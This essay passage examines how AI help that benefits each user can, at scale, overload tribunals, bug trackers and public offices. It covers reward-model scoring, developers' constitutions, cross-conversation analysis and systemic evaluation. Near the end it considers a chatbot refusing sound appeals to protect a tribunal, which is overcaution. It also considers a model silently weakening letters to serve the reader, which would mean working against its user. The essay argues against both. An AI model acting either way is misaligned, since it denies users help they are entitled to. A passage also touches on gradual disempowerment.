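Governments in the study have so far used AI tools more often than friction. But nearly all of those tools handled a single step, such as sorting public comments by sentiment, and would do little to help an office whose requests had doubled. The study also didn't measure how much each response reduced delays.

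Friction can be as fair as free access, or fairer, because long delays also hurt vulnerable people. In an office that can handle 10 cases a day and receives 9.9, a case takes ten days on average, including the wait. If a fee deters about one applicant in eleven, arrivals fall to 9 a day and the average drops to one day. If those who drop out had hopeless claims, nearly everyone benefits. If they couldn't pay, the service is faster because it excludes the people who may need it most. The office's delay statistics would be the same in both cases.

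Schmitz and colleagues advise governments to prepare before a surge by finding out which services are most exposed, adding digital identity to those first, and settling which responses are legal. In many places, for example, an agency cannot legally charge for a welfare application. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests.

For some benefits, the government could do without applications that chatbots can write and officials must read. An office that already has records of people's incomes and ages can work out who qualifies and pay them. In the earlier example of a £1,000 benefit, 100,000 people qualified and 60 percent claimed. Paying all of them automatically would raise spending from £60 million to £100 million. A government that couldn't fund the extra £40 million would have to lower the payment or tighten the eligibility rules, and either would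 usually require new legislation.

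## Whether aligning single interactions misses the total effect

Most of the remedies so far leave the work to the institutions that receive the letters and claims. Developers could act earlier by training their models to consider the burden on other people. That would be a task for alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, but most alignment training and testing is based on one response or conversation at a time.

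### How a response gets its score

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. They then train it on examples of good answers, and after that on comparisons. A person or an AI grader sees a request with two possible responses and picks the better one. From many such choices, the developer builds a reward model, a second model that gives any response a score. A common version uses this formula:

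chance that a judge prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores one point more than B, judges should prefer A about 73 percent of the time. The developer then adjusts the assistant to raise its average score. For programming and mathematics, an automatic check, such as running the code to see whether it works, can replace the judge.

Some of Anthropic's judges are AI systems that apply written principles. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses its constitution, a long description of the values and behaviour it wants from Claude, to create training examples and rank responses. Claude generates many kinds of these examples, according to the company's announcement, *Claude’s new constitution*.

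Developers also test models one response or conversation at a time, either by counting the acceptable responses to a set of requests or by having a grader read whole conversations. OpenAI has also asked members of the public to judge responses, and they agreed about 80 percent of the time with an AI grader that applies the company's own rules. Most of the disagreements concerned political or sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience. The members of the public who judge a response still don't have to deal with its consequences.

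Suppose a user asks an AI to write an appeal against a £70 parking fine. It could write a one-page letter or a twelve-page letter that cites old cases. If the longer letter raises the chance of success from 40 to 42 percent, it is worth £1.40 more to the user, who will probably rate it higher. The official who reads it isn't asked to rate it, but needs 45 minutes instead of five. At £18 an hour, the extra 40 minutes cost the council £12.

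### The argument and its premises

The case against relying on such scores has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each response can be good for the user who asked for it.
2. Some costs fall on other people and depend on the total number of responses.
3. A score for one response doesn't contain that total.
4. High scores on every response therefore don't rule out a large volume harm.

Each response can be good for its user, in the sense that the user is better off with it than without it given what everyone else does, even if users as a group end up no better off. Suppose 50 people apply for a job and the employer interviews five, so the average chance of an interview is 10 percent. The first applicant to write their cover letter with AI might raise their chance to 20 percent. Once all 50 use it, the average is still 10 percent. Anyone who stopped would now do worse than the others, so all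 50 could honestly rate the AI's help as useful.

Users also misjudge some responses. For example, they give high ratings to some conversations that seem to have misled them. This is a separate problem that a better grader could correct.

The evidence for burdens that depend on total use is very good for duplicate bug reports, where maintainers can count the copies. It is weaker for British employment tribunals, because nobody has shown how much of the rise in claims AI caused. Extra use can also benefit people other than the user. Everyone who relies on curl is safer when someone reports a real vulnerability, so the burden on its maintainers is only part of the total effect.

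Whether a score could contain the total is harder to settle. The queueing model used earlier also shows how much delay one more case imposes on everyone else:

delay imposed on others = arrivals / (capacity − arrivals)²

If an office can handle 10 cases a day, one more case delays the other applicants by a combined 0.03 days when two cases arrive per day, 2 days when eight arrive, and 38 days when 9.5 arrive. The applicant's letter could be identical each time, so no grader could work out the delay from its text.

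A developer could supply the missing information from outside, much as a city sets a congestion charge:

score = benefit to the user − (reader's minutes × price per minute)

With reading time priced at 30 pence a minute, the twelve-page parking appeal would lose £12 for the extra reading and gain £1.40 for its better chance of success, so the shorter letter would score higher. This scoring could work well for length, because nearly every reader's time is worth something. It would work less well for deciding whether someone should file at all, because that depends on how busy a particular office is that week, which the developer usually doesn't know.

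Other group effects are easier to measure before a model's release. If a grader scores 100 story ideas one at a time, 100 copies of the same good idea all get high marks. A grader that sees the whole batch will notice the repetition, and the developer can reward variety.

With agents, some of the volume also occurs within a single task. A grader can see the number when someone tells an agent to apply for 1,000 jobs, but no single conversation contains it when 1,000 people each ask for help with one application. The third premise is therefore true of scores that use only one conversation, but developers could build scores that use more.

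Evaluating responses one at a time can miss their total effect. Suppose each response is worth $10 to its user, and the total cost to others is half a cent times the square of the number of responses. With 1,000 responses, users gain $10,000 and others lose $5,000. With 2,000, the gains and losses are both $20,000. With 3,000, users gain $30,000 and others lose $45,000. If each response is scored by its value to the user, the average score is the same in all three cases.

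The example shows that a service can score well on single responses and still cause a net loss, but not that any real service does. The quality of single responses still matters, because the number of errors also grows with use.

### Which harms would remain

The harms described so far can be sorted by whether each would remain if every output were ideal for its user. An ideal output here is honest, free of mistakes and as useful as possible for what the user wants to do, given how everyone else behaves.

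| Harm | If every output were ideal for its user | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rare dangerous answers | Would disappear | An ideal answer isn't dangerous to the person who asked |
| False bug reports and invented references | Would disappear | An ideal output contains nothing false |
| Hopeless legal claims | Would mostly disappear | The user would learn that the claim is hopeless, though some would file anyway |
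| Many people misled by the same error | Would shrink greatly | There would be few errors to share |
| Sameness of ideas | Might persist | The best idea for each person may be the same one |
| Crowding caused by identical advice | Would remain unless the advice varied | Each recommendation would be good by itself |
| Queues of sound claims, papers and bug reports | Would remain | Each still takes someone's time |
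| Duplicate bug reports | Would remain | Each report is correct, and its sender can't see the others |
| Lost signals in cover letters | Would remain or worsen | Every applicant could send an excellent letter |
| Unwanted sales emails | Would remain or worsen | A more persuasive email makes more recipients worth contacting |

Better answers can reduce volume by discouraging hopeless claims. In one version of the earlier example, an office received 500 more appeals, of which only 25 would succeed. If honest advice persuaded 60 percent of the other 475 people to drop theirs, the office would receive 285 fewer. Honest advice would also encourage people with strong cases who had never thought of appealing, so the total could still rise, but a larger share of the appeals would deserve the time they took.

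Whether sameness persists depends on what users want. A novelist who asks for a plot usually wants one that other novelists don't have, so an ideal answer would be distinctive. A research team looking for a cure may just want the idea most likely to work. In the earlier example, AI advice doubled each team's chance of success, so each team had good reason to be satisfied with it, but it more than halved the chance that any team would find a cure.

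### Developers' rules about scale

Developers already tell their models to consider more than the person asking. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices", because many people send it similar messages. It suggests imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message and looking for the best response to all of them.

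One example is a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed. Most people who ask are curious or want to avoid an accident, and the few with bad intentions could easily find the answer elsewhere, so Claude should explain which chemicals to keep apart. Claude should refuse some other requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, because the possible harm is so great.

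This exercise addresses uncertainty about who is asking, but by itself it doesn't address what happens when all 1,000 people act on the answer. If 1,000 tenants with sound cases ask for help with an appeal, helping is clearly the best response to each of them, but the tribunal still gets 1,000 appeals. To detect harm from that volume, one would also have to ask where the appeals will go and who will read them.

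Some of these problems have a simple solution. In an earlier example, a chatbot sent 300 people to a trail with 40 parking spaces. If it knew of ten suitable trails, each with 40 parking spaces, and recommended one at random to each person, about 30 people would go to each trail and the car parks would rarely be full. The chatbot wouldn't need to know how many others had asked that day. Some people would get a slightly less suitable trail, but most would prefer that to having nowhere to park. A tenant's appeal can't be redirected this way, because usually only one tribunal can hear it.

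The constitution covers several other effects of scale. It lists the number of people affected among the factors for weighing a harm. It warns that because Claude talks to so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society, including "a homogenization of views". It also says Claude should be cautious about acting on its own judgement, partly because it could repeat an error across many conversations.

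Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people. The comparison suggests a limit to what a model can do. A contractor can make sure a house won't fall on the neighbours, but doesn't decide how many houses the town should have. The planning office decides that, because it can see all the applications.

Anthropic can do some of this planning for Claude. The constitution explains that the company sees patterns across many interactions that a single conversation may not reveal, and can use them to write more specific guidelines. If it learned that long complaints were overwhelming a public office, for example, it could tell Claude to write shorter ones. How well this works depends on what Anthropic notices and on whether Claude follows the guidelines. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's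 behaviour doesn't always match the constitution.

OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution is its Model Spec. The version published on 29 October 2026 is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attention to the circumstances of those affected.

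A model could apply these values to volume harm, since a tribunal's backlog is foreseeable and its staff are among those affected. But the foreseeable effect of one more appeal is that someone spends an hour reading it, which is little to ask for a fair hearing. The backlog becomes a reason to act differently only if the model considers all the appeals together.

The new version also weakens the protection against one kind of spillover. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that users can now explicitly override the rule that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but also reports an assessment by Anthropic's model Claude Opus that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. Either way, users make part of the decision, and they may have little reason to care about harm to strangers.

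### Looking across conversations

Developers can also analyse many conversations together without reading each one. In Anthropic's method, language models remove private details, summarise each conversation and sort the summaries into categories. Researchers then study the categories and the number of conversations in each. One such study used 700,000 conversations to examine the values Claude expresses.

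Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75 percent of American conversations concerned politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 percent were about elections or voting. Only 0.01 percent asked whom or what to vote for, and 0.002 percent broke the company's rules on elections. The last two figures are rough because they represent only about 25 and 5 conversations, even if the whole sample was American.

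A developer could use the same method to warn institutions of a surge. If the number of people drafting employment claims doubled in June, the developer could tell the tribunals before most of the claims arrived. The analysis could also show whether the drafts were getting longer, or whether hundreds of users were reporting the same bug.

A chatbot developer can count the tribunal claims its users draft, but it can't tell from that count how much extra work the drafts will cause, because it doesn't see what happens after the conversation. Suppose 10,000 users draft a claim in one month. If half of them never file it and a quarter would have filed anyway, the tribunals receive 2,500 additional claims. If nearly everyone files and few would have done so without AI, they receive almost 10,000. The developer's count is the same in both cases, and it leaves out everyone who used another company's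 chatbot.

Tribunals know how many claims arrive and how long each takes, but they seldom know which ones AI helped to write. Combining their records with developers' counts of drafts would be more informative than using either alone, especially if several developers published their counts in the same format. A developer might hesitate to publish figures that connect its product to a backlog, and a small office's figures could identify individual claimants. Publishing only monthly totals for broad categories would avoid most of the privacy problem.

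### Testing effects on society

Some researchers want safety testing to routinely include effects on society. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) proposes three layers of evaluation. Capability evaluation tests the AI system alone, for example by checking how often its statements are false. Human interaction evaluation studies what happens when people use the system, such as whether they believe the false statements. Systemic impact evaluation examines effects on institutions, the economy and the environment.

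*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper about disagreement among the people who label data for AI, describes the last layer as including effects that emerge only at scale, such as political polarisation and changes in trust in public media. In this account, capability tests provide early signs of harm but can't establish by themselves that it will occur.

A tool can succeed at some of the three layers and not others. Freelancer.com's AI letter writer produced better-matched letters and apparently got its users more callbacks, so it looked like a success at the first two layers, but hiring across the whole market didn't rise.

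An experiment that randomizes individuals can miss a tool's effect on a whole market. Suppose 100 people apply for work, employers always interview ten of them, and a researcher gives AI to a random half of the applicants. If the half with AI gets seven interviews and the other half gets three, AI seems to more than double an applicant's chances. But employers still interview only ten people, so giving AI to everyone would leave the average chance at 10 percent. To measure the effect on the whole market, the researcher would have to give AI to everyone in some towns and nobody in others, then compare the towns.

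A developer can't do this in a laboratory before release. It could release a feature region by region, but a chatbot with a billion users is already available almost everywhere, and people in a region without one company's feature can use another company's. Systemic evaluation will therefore often come after the harm has begun, like the air-quality checks in New York after the congestion charge. It can still be useful then if an institution can reverse the damage, as most can with a backlog.

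Others worry about damage that accumulates until it is hard to reverse. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), contrasts a sudden catastrophe caused by a very powerful AI system with a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until one more shock causes a collapse. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. As AI replaces that work and participation, people could lose influence even if no AI system tries to seize power.

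The constitution makes a related argument about coups. People who seize power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, and AI could remove this check by doing the work instead. The constitution says Claude should refuse such work, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Refusing single requests can preserve the check because each request is part of something wrong and the model can recognise it. The model has no comparable reason to refuse to help with a sound appeal to a tribunal, because the appeal is legitimate.

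The backlogs described so far give only limited support to predictions of collapse. They show that an institution can suffer when many people each act reasonably, which both accounts require. But Kasirzadeh's account also requires damage in one place to make the next shock worse. So far, institutions have mostly responded in ways that limit the damage, such as arXiv's cap and curl's month without reports. Stronger evidence would be a backlog that spread from one institution to another, for example if tribunal delays led employers to ignore the law, which then led to more claims.

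### Leaving the total to institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, consider alignment only one of many defences society needs. They think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protections that don't depend on how each model behaves. They also argue that existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform.

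The essay by Kapoor and colleagues announces a research organisation and isn't a study of volume harm, but its approach fits the problem well. They accept the common objection to predictions of rapid medical progress, that clinical trials take years, but think the next step is to ask how trials could become faster without becoming less safe. Similarly, when a tribunal is the bottleneck, people should examine its forms, staff and procedures, and not only call for fewer claims.

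Institutions have two advantages over developers here. A tribunal knows the total number of claims because it receives those written with any model or with none. It can also set a rule for all claimants, who can challenge it in public. The main weakness of relying on institutions is that the most exposed ones often have little money and change slowly. Curl's maintainers, for example, can't reform the whole software industry. Developers release new models every few months, so changing how those models write could help sooner than reforming the tribunals.

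### Should a model refuse in order to limit the total?

A model could reduce volume harm most directly by turning some people away. Suppose a tribunal can handle 1,000 appeals a month, and 1,200 people with sound cases ask a chatbot for help. To protect the tribunal, the chatbot would have to refuse 200 people who had done nothing wrong. It couldn't easily choose the least deserving, since it handles each case separately and gets only one side's account. Those who could afford a lawyer would appeal anyway, so the loss would fall mainly on people with no other help.

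Both companies' documents give reasons against this. Askell and colleagues write that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe, because failing to help usually has downsides. OpenAI's Model Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns that a model that privately decides "what future society should choose" is "risking paternalism or worse". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue on their own. Kapoor and colleagues also count bans on AI legal advice among the policies that preserve the status quo and hold back progress.

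Refusing also wouldn't reduce the total much if people can use another model. If a chatbot with 30 percent of users stopped drafting appeals, and 80 percent of the people it refused went to a competitor, the number of AI-drafted appeals would fall by 6 percent. The people who gave up would probably include many who had already struggled with the first attempt. If all the large developers refused together, a few companies would be deciding who gets to use the courts, and people could still run an open model.

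The objection is compatible with a model sometimes turning down an innocent person for the sake of others. The constitution accepts such refusals when a request could help someone build a weapon capable of mass killing. In those cases, a single misuse could be catastrophic, and few people have a legitimate need for the information. But with appeals, each additional case does very little harm, the person may urgently need help, and the tribunal has better ways to manage its workload.

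The objection also has little force against milder measures that leave the decision to the user. A chatbot can write shorter letters by default, give an honest estimate of a claim's chance of success, and check whether a bug has already been reported publicly. Before an agent sends an application, it can tell the user that 40 others have already gone out that day. Shorter letters alone could save officials a lot of time. If 1,500 appeals take an official four hours each, the total is 6,000 hours. Shorter letters that take one hour each would reduce it to 1,500.

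Brevity sometimes hurts the user, as when cutting the parking appeal from twelve pages to one lowered its chance of success by two percentage points. A model that accepted the lower chance without telling the user would be working partly for the council. But if the council limited every appeal to two pages, the model could follow the limit and still do its best for the user, since the council would reject a longer letter. Whether such a limit is fair depends on why long letters win more often. If they contain relevant facts that don't fit on two pages, some people will lose appeals they should have won, and the council should allow exceptions. If long letters win because tired officials give in, the limit doesn't hurt anyone with a good case.
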